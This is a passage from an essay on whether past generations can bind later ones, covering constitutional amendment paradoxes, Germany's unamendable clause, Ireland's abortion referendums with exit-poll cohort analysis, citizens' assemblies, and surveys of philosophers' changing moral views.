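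Even so, Hume's conclusion is about prudence. He shows that a society can't start afresh with each generation, but he doesn't show that the old have a right to get their way. He accepts that every institution needs some innovation, though he warns that violent change generally does more harm than good. He admits that the upheavals under Henry VIII and Charles I turned out well, but insists that nobody should treat them as precedents.

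Edmund Burke offered a more ambitious defence of the past in 1790, the year of Madison's reply. He described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, because its aims take many generations to achieve (Dees 2023, *A Partnership for the Ages*). He thought traditions contain "the collected reason of ages". On this view, an old institution may embody more experience than any one generation could gather, including experience that nobody has put into words. People who abolish it because they cannot see its purpose may be trusting their own reasoning too much.

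Thomas Paine answered that the dead and the unborn do not exist, so neither can have any obligation to the other, let alone a right to control them for ever. Dees thinks this goes too far, because we ordinarily believe that we wrong a dead grandmother if we ignore her wish to be buried beside her husband, or a dead politician if we spread lies about him. But he says the dead can have interests without the living having any weighty duty to serve them. He proposes that no generation should impose an obligation on another that it would be unwilling to fulfil itself. Founders who rejected their ancestors' constitution would fail this test if they demanded that their successors keep the new one.

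Burke's argument about experience is a better reason for consulting past generations than for obeying them. It is strongest for customs that people could have dropped if the customs had worked badly, and the suppression of heresy was not one of these. And if the living must judge which traditions contain wisdom, they still make the final decision.

Dees notes another difficulty: nobody outside the partnership can enforce its terms. Anyone appointed to speak for the dead or the unborn is alive now and shares the interests of the living, whereas the nobleman's wife knew the man she had made her promise to.

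### A law against binding later generations

Revolutionary France came close to adopting Jefferson's principle. Article 28 of its 1793 declaration of rights reads, in Afonso da Silva's translation, "a generation cannot subject future generations to its own laws". According to his *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004), the article drew on the ideas of the philosopher Condorcet.

The article has no expiry date, so it seems to bind future generations itself. If it is simply a law that the generation of 1793 made, then by its own terms later generations need not obey it and are free to bind their successors. Jefferson's proposal has the same flaw. He wanted the new French constitution to forbid debts of more than 19 years, but by his reasoning the prohibition would itself expire after 19 years. The next generation could then decline to renew it and borrow at the expense of the one after.

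The article makes better sense as a moral claim. If no generation may bind another, later generations should respect this because it is true, not because French legislators voted for it. This removes the paradox, but defenders of almost any permanent rule can say the same. Opponents of slavery and opponents of contraception can each claim that a permanent ban reflects a moral truth rather than the will of one generation, so we still have to ask who is right.

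### Can an amendment clause amend itself?

Most constitutions contain a clause that describes how to change them. A generation that finds the procedure too strict may want to change that clause too, and the only legal means of doing so is usually the clause itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued in 1969 that this involves a contradiction. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out the argument as an inference. With some voting rules filled in, it runs:

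1. An amendment is valid if and only if two thirds approve it.
2. Two thirds have approved a new rule, under which an amendment is valid if and only if half approve it.
3. So the new rule is valid.

An amendment approved by 55% is invalid under the rule in the first line but valid under the rule declared valid in the last line. The conclusion therefore contradicts a premise, which cannot happen in a valid inference from consistent premises. So if lawmaking consists of drawing valid conclusions from existing law, the clause cannot authorise its own replacement.

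The natural reply is that the two rules never apply at the same time. Suber answers on Ross's behalf that the new rule gets its authority from the old one, so the old one has to be a premise in the inference that replaces it. Afonso da Silva reports one of Ross's examples, in which a son must obey his father in everything. If the father tells him to stop obeying, and the son becomes independent for that reason, he is still obeying, and the father could end his independence with another order.

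Ross also argued that a sentence about itself, such as "this very statement is false", never specifies what it is about, because whenever we look up which statement it refers to, we find the same words again. As Clark explains in *Self-Amendment Paradox*, an amendment clause refers partly to itself because it belongs to the constitution whose amendment it regulates. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a clause can refer to itself harmlessly if it also refers to other things. For example, "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" is intelligible. Suber thinks Hart was clearly right, and says that Ross narrowed his claim in response to such criticism.

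#### Ross's unchangeable rule

To avoid saying that amendment clauses can never change, Ross supposed that an unwritten rule stands behind them. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that the present clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on. Parents can similarly tell their children to obey a babysitter, and anyone she appoints if she has to leave. The written clause can then change under the unwritten rule, which itself never changes.

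This result is strange in a debate about whether the past can bind the present, because it makes permanent a rule that nobody voted for. The philosopher Norbert Hoerster raised a good objection, which Afonso da Silva endorses. If settlers on a desert island adopt Ross's rule, and each of the next hundred generations replaces the amendment clause, the 101st generation may no longer know what the original rule was. Even if they do know, it makes no difference to them, because what matters is whether they accept the clause they now have.

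Suber adds in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* that Ross showed only that his theory needs such a rule, which is not evidence that any legal system contains one.

#### Acceptance

Hart rejected the assumption that produces the contradiction, which is that a legislature making a new rule is drawing a conclusion from premises. On his theory, a legal system's basic rules ultimately get their authority from officials using them and the population generally going along. A new amendment clause can acquire this authority even if it contradicts the old one. Suber compares this to a contract with a clause forbidding the parties to revoke it. They still can, because the contract always depended on their agreement and not on the clause.

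Suber thinks Ross found a real contradiction but was wrong to suppose that it matters in law. Forty-seven American states have changed the amendment clauses of their constitutions, and no court has struck down such a change as contradictory. Summarizing his book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, Suber (1990) concludes that law "can tolerate paradox but cannot tolerate immutability". Even a rule that forbids its own repeal lasts only as long as people accept it.

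Hart's theory resembles Madison's idea of tacit assent but is more modest. Suber, in *Hart's Theory of Acceptance*, stresses that citizens can accept a legal system in Hart's sense without consenting to it, and even without knowing its basic rules. Hume's peasant poses no problem for the theory because it is meant to explain what makes a rule law, not whether anyone ought to obey it. Under this theory, dead founders have only the legal power that the living allow them, but that doesn't answer Jefferson's question of how much the living should allow.

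Hart called an unlimited power to make laws "self-embracing" if it includes the power to give itself up, and "continuing" if its holder always keeps it whole and so can never permanently limit it. Jefferson in effect treats the people's power as continuing, since he holds that every generation must receive it undiminished. Someone who thinks a people may lawfully bind its descendants for ever treats the power as self-embracing, but the first generation to use it in this way leaves later generations with less power than it had.

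### Germany's unamendable clause

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, puts some principles beyond amendment. It was adopted in 1949, after a dictatorship had destroyed the country's previous democracy. *Inviolable*, from Facts about Germany, explains that a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament can amend most of the Basic Law and has done so many times. But Article 79(3) rules out any amendment affecting the principles in Article 1, which protects human dignity, and Article 20, which covers democracy and the rule of law. Article 79(3) also protects the country's division into federal states and the states' part in making laws.

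Article 79(3) does not explicitly protect itself from amendment. Some lawyers have argued that such clauses are therefore open to a double amendment, in which parliament first repeals the clause and then changes what it protected. The Swiss writer Hans Haug defended the idea in 1947, and Manoel Gonçalves Ferreira Filho has applied it to a similar clause in Brazil.

Afonso da Silva argues that a parliament amending a constitution uses a limited power it received from the constitution's makers, and that nobody who receives a limited power can remove its limits himself. Similarly, a president cannot extend his own powers merely because the constitution does not forbid it. Afonso da Silva applies the same reasoning to ordinary amendment clauses, so he thinks that even changing the majority required for an amendment breaks with the existing constitution. People may accept the change and the courts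 may apply it, but in his view it legally starts a new constitution.

The practice of the 47 states seems to support Hart on this point, unless nearly every American state has had a small, unnoticed revolution. The argument is more persuasive about clauses like Germany's, where the founders said explicitly what parliament may not do. The jurist Hans Kelsen opposed such clauses because constitutions have to change with the times, but he agreed that no legal procedure can remove them once they exist.

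Even an unamendable clause doesn't make anything permanent. A later generation of Germans could adopt a new constitution, as Article 146 of the Basic Law provides. The clause prevents parliament from dismantling democracy through a series of lawful steps, each with the necessary majority, and it forces anyone who wants to abolish democracy to admit that they are breaking with the existing order. Someone worried about small approved changes, like those that turn Gandhi into a murderer in the thought experiment, could see the clause as a fence against them.

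Germany's ban on amending certain constitutional principles cannot guarantee that later generations will mean the same thing by "human dignity". Living judges decide what the words require, and they can disagree about how far the protection extends. Afonso da Silva cites a decision in which the Federal Constitutional Court, by five votes to three, cast doubt on whether the protected principles were unchangeable. German lawyers almost unanimously rejected the decision.

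### Odysseus and the constitution

The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster made Odysseus the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), which treats self-binding as a rational way for imperfectly rational people to deal with their weakness. The idea extends easily to a people that adopts a constitution in a calm moment to protect itself from its later passions.

Elster himself later doubted the comparison. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he acknowledged that constitutions often bind the framers' political opponents and later generations rather than the framers themselves. A society also has nobody outside it to enforce its constitution, whereas Odysseus had a crew with wax in their ears to keep him tied up.

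Jeremy Waldron's deeper objection, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), is that citizens who disagree about rights are not in Odysseus's position. Odysseus knew that the song would overpower his judgement, and he and his later self did not disagree about whether sailing onto the rocks was a good idea. But a later majority that thinks the founders were mistaken may have considered the question just as carefully as they did, so calling its members weak-willed assumes that the founders were right. Waldron imagines a woman who settles on one view of God, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. If she later has doubts and wants to read the books again, the friend would be taking sides in her argument with herself by refusing to return the key, rather than protecting her from weakness.

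The comparison with Odysseus still works for some rules. People may foresee that they will panic after a terrorist attack, and may agree both before and after the panic that they should not make permanent laws during it. A compulsory delay, or a second vote some months after the first, deals with that problem and still lets a lasting majority get its way. But Odysseus meant his crew to untie him once the ship was past the Sirens. Most constitutional clauses have no expiry date, although Jefferson's would have had one.

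### How long constitutions last

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied constitutions adopted since 1789 and estimated that half last no more than 19 years.

The match with Jefferson's figure is a coincidence. He calculated how long it takes for half of a country's adults to die, while constitutions also end because of coups, wars and changes of regime. If a general abolishes a constitution after 19 years, it has not ended because a new generation considered it and rejected it. A constitution's long life does not prove that people endorse it either, since it may be too hard to replace.

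Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, more detailed, and made and maintained by more groups. These are correlations, and stable countries may find it easier to write such constitutions. But the finding about amendment suggests that founders who make everything difficult to change may lose the whole document sooner. The Basic Law has lasted since 1949, about four times the 19 years Jefferson would have allowed, with frequent amendments and a small unamendable core.

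## Ireland's Eighth Amendment: an abortion clause adopted in 1983 and repealed in 2018

Irish voters wrote a moral judgment on abortion into their constitution in September 1983 and removed it in May 2018, each time with about two thirds in favour.

Abortion had been a crime in Ireland since at least 1861, and the campaigners of the early 1980s wanted to protect the existing ban. Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *The Death of Conservative Ireland?*, trace the campaign to events in the United States, where the Supreme Court had established a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973). Irish conservatives feared that their own judges might do the same. Judges could strike down an ordinary statute and legislators could repeal it, but only a referendum can change the Irish constitution. A constitutional clause would therefore protect the ban from courts and parliament, though a simple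 majority of later voters could still remove the clause.

In the clause, the state acknowledged "the right to life of the unborn" and promised to defend that right by law "as far as practicable", with "due regard to the equal right to life of the mother". Referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018* (2018) reproduces the text.

Those words left open what should happen when the two rights conflict, so judges had to interpret them, which the campaigners had hoped to avoid. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in the case of a suicidal 14-year-old girl who was pregnant after a rape. It held that the clause itself allowed an abortion if the mother's life was at risk, including from suicide.

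Governments then went back to the voters several times.

| Date | Proposal | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1983 | Add the clause | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| November 1992 | Rule out suicide risk as a ground for abortion | 34.6% | 65.4% |
| November 1992 | Protect the freedom to travel abroad for an abortion | 62.4% | 37.6% |
| November 1992 | Protect access to information about services abroad | 59.9% | 40.1% |
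| March 2002 | Rule out suicide risk, second attempt | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| May 2018 | Replace the clause | 66.4% | 33.6% |

The proposals differed too much for these numbers to show a steady liberal trend. According to Elkink and colleagues, the 2002 proposal was narrowly defeated because liberals, who found it too strict, and the most committed opponents of abortion both voted against it. The 1992 votes suggest that many people wanted to keep abortion out of Ireland without stopping women from getting one in England. The political scientist Richard Sinnott estimated that voters in the early 1990s fell into conservative, pragmatic and liberal camps of about equal size.

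### The Citizens' Assembly

Politicians were reluctant to reopen the question, and in 2016 the government referred it to a Citizens' Assembly. Mary Laffoy, the Supreme Court judge who chaired it, described its work to a committee of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2017). The polling company Red C recruited 99 members at random, within quotas for age, sex, social class and region. They met over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 and heard from 25 experts on law, medicine and ethics. Laffoy wanted impartial speakers, except on ethics, where advocates for each side argued about the moral status of the foetus and women's reproductive autonomy. Members also heard from 17 campaign and representative groups, listened to six women describe how the clause had affected them, and could read more than 13,000 public submissions.

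Members of the Citizens' Assembly voted in secret, and each ballot depended on the result of the one before (Citizens' Assembly, 2017). By 79 votes to 12, they recommended that the clause should not stay as it was. They agreed much less about what should happen next, preferring by 50 votes to 39 to replace or amend it rather than delete it. By 51 to 38, they chose a new provision that would explicitly authorise parliament to legislate on abortion and on the rights of the unborn and the woman. In a later ballot, 64% thought abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons, at least in early pregnancy.

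The quotas did not cover members' opinions on abortion, so the 99 could have begun more liberal or more conservative than the country. The ballots also can't show how many members changed their minds during the meetings, because they record only final views.

A parliamentary committee also recommended liberal reform, and the government called a referendum. The proposed text was shorter than the one the assembly had wanted. It replaced the clause with a single sentence allowing the law to regulate the termination of pregnancy, and it did not mention the rights of the unborn or the woman.

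### Two readings of the repeal

Many supporters of repeal think the voters of 1983 made a mistake. In their view, the clause weighed a pregnant woman's life against that of a foetus and left out her health and her judgement about what she could bear. They can point to the death of Savita Halappanavar, who died of sepsis in a Galway hospital in 2012 after doctors refused her request for an abortion during a miscarriage. Amnesty International's *Overwhelming vote for complete constitutional and legal reform* (2017) welcomed the assembly's recommendations as a "vindication of women's and girls' human rights".

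Many opponents of repeal think the country stopped recognising a truth, that an unborn child is a human being whose right to life does not depend on its age, its health or whether anybody wants it. In their view, the clause protected people who could not vote or speak for themselves. Tragedies like Halappanavar's called for better medical care and clearer guidance for doctors, but could not justify removing that protection. The Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, a British campaign group, said in *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland* that the assembly had voted to legalise "the killing of unborn babies".

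We can examine whether new facts could decide between these readings by using the test proposed earlier for usury and considering what the voters of 1983 would have concluded from their own values and later beliefs. Some would surely have hesitated if they had foreseen the case of the 14-year-old or Halappanavar's death. But a third of those who voted in 2018 had heard about these cases, often at great length, and still wanted to keep the clause. The facts were probably enough to change the verdict of someone who had expected the clause to protect mothers and children equally well, but they were not enough for someone who thought a few terrible cases, however badly handled, could not outweigh the lives the clause saved.

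Each side can also explain away the other's majority. Weekly attendance at mass fell from 90% in 1973 to 48% in 2001, and a survey by Elkink and colleagues on the day of the 2018 vote put it at 30%. The share of people who trusted the church fell from just over half in 1981 to just over a fifth in 2008, while belief in God fell only from 97% to 92%. A supporter of repeal may say that people in 1983 deferred to the bishops and have since learned to think for themselves. An opponent may answer that people lost trust in the bishops for other reasons and then gave up a sound conviction along with that trust. Both explanations fit the figures, and neither shows that the other side's view is false.

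### Changed minds and new voters

Everyone who was eligible to vote in 1983 was at least 52 in May 2018. Most of the 2018 electorate had never had a vote on the original clause, and many who had voted for it had died. The replacement of older voters by younger ones could therefore have reversed the result even if nobody had changed their mind.

The best way to find out would be to follow the same people, or at least the same birth cohorts, from one vote to the other. Official results do not record voters' ages, so a rougher method is to compare the whole electorate of 1983 with the older voters in two exit polls from 2018. McShane's *Thirty-sixth Amendment to the Constitution Exit Poll* (2018) reports a survey of 3,779 voters commissioned by the broadcaster RTÉ and several universities. Ipsos MRBI's *Exit Poll Results Eighth Amendment Referendum* (2018) covers 4,501 voters and was commissioned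 by the *Irish Times*. Both polls found a similar pattern in the share voting Yes to repeal.

| Age in 2018 | McShane | Ipsos MRBI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 87.6% | 87% |
| 25–34 | 84.6% | 83% |
| 35–49 | 72.8% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 63.7% | 63% |
| 65 and over | 41.3% | 40% |

In McShane's sample, people aged 50 and over made up 38% of voters, and about 54% of them voted Yes. Among younger voters, it was about 79%. In 1983, only 33.1% of voters had opposed the clause. We can split the increase in the liberal vote into the part that came from older voters and the part that came from newer ones:

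0.38 × (54.4 − 33.1) + 0.62 × (78.8 − 33.1) ≈ 8 + 28 = 36 points

By this estimate, new voters account for over three quarters of the change. If the over-50s had voted as the country did in 1983, the poll would still have shown about 61% for repeal. But older voters had also moved toward repeal, which might have won narrowly even if nobody under 50 had voted.

These figures are rough. The poll overstated the Yes vote by three points, so the figure for the over-50s would fall to about 51% if the error was the same at every age. The other poll, Ipsos MRBI (2018), was closer, putting the Yes vote at 67.65% against an official 66.4%. The over-50s group also includes people aged 50 and 51, who were too young to vote in 1983.

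A bigger problem is that those who lived until 2018 were the younger part of the 1983 electorate, and they may already have been more liberal than their elders. If 40% of them opposed the clause in 1983, they moved by only 14 points, which adds about 5 or 6 points to the national result instead of 8. The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it assumes that everyone under 50 had always held the views they expressed in 2018. Someone aged 45 may have opposed abortion at 20, and the calculation counts her change of mind as the arrival of a new voter.

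On McShane's percentages, roughly 400,000 people who were old enough to vote in 1983 backed repeal in 2018. By the official count, only 416,136 people had voted against the clause in 1983, and many of them must have died in the following 35 years. So a good number of the older repeal voters had either supported the clause in 1983 or not voted. We cannot tell how many were in each group, because nearly half of the electorate did not vote that year.

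#### What voters remembered

McShane reports that 22% of the 1,268 voters asked said they had changed their mind about abortion in the past five years, including 24% of Yes voters and 16% of No voters. The pollsters did not ask which way these voters had moved, or how far, and some No voters may only have hardened a view they already held. If everyone who reported a change had switched sides, repeal would have gained about 12 points on net, which cohort replacement could hardly have produced in five years.

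Three quarters of respondents said they had always known how they would vote. Another 8% said they decided after the Halappanavar case became public, and 12% during the campaign. These answers fit the view that the result changed because new voters joined the electorate, not because people changed their minds, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. People often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Also, a woman who voted for the clause in 1983 and changed her mind in 1992 could truthfully say that she had not changed it in the past five years and had always known how she would vote in this referendum.

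Elkink and colleagues used a third of the same survey, together with the questions put to everyone, to examine which characteristics went with a Yes vote. Age and churchgoing mattered most. Only 38% of weekly churchgoers voted Yes, against 83% of everyone else. In a model with social and economic characteristics but no religious ones, a voter's odds of voting Yes were about 0.28 times those of someone 30 years younger. With religion and churchgoing included, the figure was about 0.47. Older people's greater attachment to the church therefore seems to explain part of the age gap, but much of it remains.

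They call the age pattern "clearly indicative of a cohort effect", but admit that a survey taken on one day cannot isolate one. A person's age is the current year minus her year of birth. If older people are more conservative, this could be because they grew up in a more conservative Ireland or because people become so with age. The comparison with 1983 helps a little. If ageing makes people more conservative, the survivors of the 1983 electorate should have moved towards keeping the clause. As a group, they seem to have moved the other way, so something that happened between 1983 and 2018 probably changed a fair number of minds.

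#### Was it reflection?

Even a perfect record of who changed their mind would not show how much of the reversal came from reflection. People can abandon a view because their friends have, and a 25-year-old can form a first opinion on abortion after months of careful thought, which would not count as a change of mind.

RTÉ (2018) reports that 84% of Yes voters named the right to choose as important to their decision, and 76% of No voters named the right to life of the unborn. From these figures and the totals for all voters, we can calculate that roughly one in six Yes voters also named the right to life of the unborn, and about one in seven No voters named the right to choose. These voters seem to have given some weight to the other side's main reason. The rest may have done so too but thought it less important.

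When the pollsters asked voters about their sources of information, 43% named personal stories in the media and 34% named the experiences of people they knew. Reflection can include learning from other people's lives, and someone who had never thought about a pregnancy with a fatal foetal abnormality might learn a lot from a couple who had been through one. But stories can also persuade by being vivid, and campaigners choose which ones to tell.

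Many voters were also more hesitant than the two-to-one margin suggests. McShane reports that voters placed themselves on a scale from 0 (a total ban on abortion) to 10 (abortion freely available to any woman who wants one). A quarter of Yes voters and a quarter of No voters chose a number from 4 to 6. Many people who voted on opposite sides were therefore quite close in their views, which a Yes-or-No ballot could not record.

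### How often adults change their minds

Research elsewhere supports both explanations of the Irish result. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that interviewed the same people three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014.

Kiley and Vaisey tested whether changes in people's survey answers reflect lasting changes of mind. Suppose someone answers 3 to a question and 5 two years later. If she has changed her mind, her latest answer is the best guide to the next one, so we should expect about 5. If she has a settled view and her answers fluctuate around it, both answers are equally good evidence of that view, so we should expect about 4. The researchers found that most questions fitted the settled pattern better, and that most changes were temporary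 or errors of measurement. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and for public behaviour and beliefs about high-profile issues.

This suggests that much of the change in a society's values comes from younger cohorts replacing older ones. But four years is a short time in which to observe people changing their minds about anything important. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six longer-running panels from five countries and found more lasting change within people's lives than the short panels had suggested. He argues that early experiences have a strong and lasting influence but that people can continue to adapt.

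American opinion on same-sex marriage is the standard example of rapid change. In the General Social Survey, the share who agreed that homosexual couples should have the right to marry rose from about 12% in 1988 to 46% in 2010. Baunach (2012), in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010*, used repeated surveys of different people to work out how much of this came from changed minds. The method first estimates how attitudes vary with the year of the survey and with the year of birth:

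attitude = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

The change within cohorts is b times the number of years between the surveys, and the change due to cohort replacement is c times the increase in the average birth year. Baunach found that most of the change happened within cohorts. In an earlier article covering 1988 to 2006, she had attributed about two thirds of the change to change within cohorts and one third to cohort replacement.

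The method cannot separate ageing from events that affected everyone, since b includes both. Still, if ageing usually makes people more conservative, it can hardly explain why all these cohorts became more liberal together. The result also fits Kiley and Vaisey's findings better than it might seem to, because they found lasting change more likely on public, much-debated issues, and both same-sex marriage and abortion in Ireland were such issues. But the American change took 22 years and the Irish one took 35, which left more time in Ireland for voters to die and younger people to replace them.

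### Does deliberation produce agreement?

If careful discussion tends to bring people together, the Citizens' Assembly should show what the whole country would think after reflecting. In the assembly, 64% of members favoured abortion without restriction as to reasons, and 66.4% of voters later backed repeal. These results are close, but the questions were different, and the assembly reached near-unanimity only on the narrowest grounds, such as a physical risk to the woman's life, which 99% accepted.

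The assembly's direct influence on voters is uncertain. Only 1% of those polled said they had made up their minds after its recommendations. Elkink and colleagues found that people who could answer more factual questions about the assembly were more likely to vote Yes, after allowing for their attitude to abortion. They conclude that the assembly "undoubtedly" improved the information available and contributed to the result. But trust in the assembly made no measurable difference, and people keen on reform may have paid it more attention. The assembly probably mattered more to politicians, who could now support a change without being the first to propose it.

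The best evidence on how deliberation affects disagreement comes from Deliberative Polls. Organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, compared participants' rankings of policy options before and after several of these polls. Participants tended to agree more afterwards about how the options were related, but generally not about which option was best.

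Suppose a country can ban abortion, allow it in limited circumstances, or allow it widely, and three groups of equal size rank these options as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban | Limited | Wide |
| B | Limited | Wide | Ban |
| C | Wide | Ban | Limited |

Two groups out of three prefer a ban to limited access, two prefer limited to wide access, and two prefer wide access to a ban. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, as it does for the three savers with unequal patience. The cycle arises because group C prefers either extreme to the compromise. If discussion led its members to see the options as points on a line from strict to permissive, and they moved the ban to last place, limited access would beat both alternatives by two to one. Nobody would have changed their first choice.

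Rankings that fit a line in this way are called single-peaked, because each person's approval falls as options get further from her favourite. List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one common line. This share tended to rise after deliberation, and rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Deliberation may therefore raise it least on widely discussed subjects such as abortion, perhaps because most people already have a line in mind.

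We can calculate from the assembly's vote on abortion without restriction that about 36% of members opposed it, 31% would have allowed it up to 12 weeks, 28% up to 22 weeks, and 5% at any stage. No option had a majority, but the median member, ranked from strictest to most permissive, favoured 12 weeks. If members' preferences were single-peaked, 12 weeks would have beaten a ban and every other limit in a head-to-head vote. The government promised a 12-week limit before the referendum, and parliament enacted it afterwards. Because fewer than a third of the assembly's members had chosen that limit, it was more a stable compromise than a shared conviction.

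The strongest opponents of abortion in 2002 looked more like group C. The proposal was stricter than the existing law, but they helped defeat it because they thought it wasn't strict enough. Some of them may have been holding out for a better proposal rather than ranking the options in an unusual order, but the effect on the vote was the same.

#### The referendums of March 2024

A later Irish assembly, on gender equality, had less success with voters. Two recommendations from its 2021 report led to referendums on 8 March 2024. Voters rejected a new definition of the family by 67.7% to 32.3%, and a new provision on care by 73.9% to 26.1%. Turnout was 44%, compared with 64% in 2018.

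The assembly had recommended that the constitution protect family life without limiting this protection to families based on marriage. The government instead asked voters to approve a text that added "other durable relationships" to marriage, as Ireland Votes' *39th Amendment, 2024* sets out. Opponents asked what counted as durable and who would decide.

The change to the proposal on care was larger. The constitution says the state should try to ensure mothers do not have to take paid work to the neglect of their duties in the home. The assembly wanted to replace this with an obligation to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the community. The government's version said only that the state would "strive" to support care that family members give one another. Some disability campaigners opposed it because they thought it was too weak and seemed to leave care to families.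 Conservatives opposed it because they wanted to keep the recognition of mothers. As in 2002, people with opposite aims could vote No.

The defeat therefore doesn't show that most people preferred the old wording, or that they would have rejected what the assembly proposed. Changing the wording doesn't always defeat a proposal, since the government also altered the abortion assembly's text and that proposal passed. An earlier body, the Constitutional Convention, had recommended both same-sex marriage and a lower minimum age for presidential candidates. On the same day in 2015, voters approved same-sex marriage by 62% to 38% and rejected the lower age by 73% to 27%. Members of such bodies spend whole weekends on a subject and can question experts, while most voters do not, so there is little reason to expect members and voters to agree merely because the members were drawn at random from the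 electorate.

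## Professional philosophers surveyed in 2009 and 2020

A moral philosopher can spend a career on a question that members of a citizens' assembly consider for a few weekends. If long reflection tends to produce agreement, we should expect to find agreement among philosophers.

David Bourget and David Chalmers have run the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers twice. In November 2009 they put 30 questions to the staff of 99 philosophy departments, mostly leading ones in English-speaking countries. There were 3,226 respondents, including students and philosophers from elsewhere, but Bourget and Chalmers (2014) focused on the 931 who belonged to the 99 departments. In late 2020 they invited a much wider group of 7,685 philosophers, from smaller departments and more countries, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed the survey. Everyone received 40 main questions, including the original 30,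 and at least 10 of another 60. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, combine several views, write in another, or say they did not know the issue well enough.

In 2020, 62% of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% anti-realism. They divided much more evenly over the main theories of right and wrong. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, had 37% support. Deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they would do more good, had 32%, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, had 31%. Some chose more than one theory.

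Philosophers agreed far more on two practical questions. 82% thought abortion permissible in the first three months of pregnancy, and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. They were divided on eating animals, which 48% accepted and 45% rejected. Many philosophers therefore agree about abortion and capital punishment without sharing a theory that would explain their views.

These figures are less precise than they look. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept a common complaint that the answers they offered often overlapped and did not cover every possible view.

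### Eleven years of change

The 2020 survey covered a wider group than the 2009 one, so for comparisons over time the two surveyors used only 100 departments, chosen by criteria similar to those of 2009. Of the 2,407 philosophers in these departments, 648 (27%) completed the survey. The surveyors also traced the people from the original group who answered both times. The table gives the percentage who chose each answer and no other.

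| Answer | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Divert a trolley from five people to one | 68.2 | 66.2 | 74.8 | 67.4 |
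| Do not divert it | 7.6 | 11.9 | 6.2 | 10.7 |

The 2020 questionnaire made it easier to choose several answers at once, which lowers the share choosing only one. Bourget and Chalmers therefore measured a view's "swing", the change in its share minus the average change for the answers to that question. Realism gained 3.5 points at the similar departments, but the average change for realism and anti-realism was a gain of 0.8, so realism's swing was 2.7.

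This change is small. If the two surveys were separate random samples, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about five points in the share of realists. But the samples weren't random, since nearly three quarters of the philosophers at the similar departments did not complete the 2020 survey, and they may think differently from those who did.

The percentages for repeat respondents move in steps of about 0.3 points, which implies there were roughly 340 of them. Most of their swings were under two points. Bourget and Chalmers think this tends to confirm the impression that philosophers do not often change their views, but a swing measures only the net change. If forty realists and forty anti-realists had swapped positions, the swing would have been zero. We would need to compare each person's two answers to know how many had changed their minds.

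Turnover can also change a profession's views, as it changed Ireland's electorate. One question asked whether a person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. At the similar departments, "yes" led by 34.9% to 29.8% in 2009, but "no" led by 33.2% to 29.6% in 2020. Among repeat respondents, the two answers were tied in both years. The reversal therefore seems to have come from new people, or at least from different people answering. On consequentialism, by contrast, repeat respondents swung four points away from the view while the departments as a whole hardly moved, though some of those who seemed to abandon it may only have selected a second answer as well.

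The surveys were eleven years apart, which is perhaps a third of a philosopher's career, and two surveys are not enough to distinguish a trend from a fluctuation. The bishops at Lambeth took 22 years to reverse their position on contraception. Bourget and Chalmers first asked about abortion, capital punishment and eating meat in 2020, so we don't know whether philosophers' views on these have changed.

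### Which case comes first

Agreement among philosophers would be less impressive if their judgements depended on the order in which they considered cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of moral cases in varying order. The order affected the judgements of all three groups to a similar degree.

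*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) reports an attempt to find conditions in which the effect would shrink. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read two cases about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone stops it by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Instead of Push, half the participants read a variant called Drop, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

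Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 (mildly good) when people read it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it second. That difference of 0.62 standard deviations is fairly large for such a small change to a questionnaire. Push moved much less, from 5.5 when read first to 5.2 when read second. As a result, 24% of participants who saw Switch first gave both acts the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. The order affected philosophers' ratings about as much as those of the other academics.

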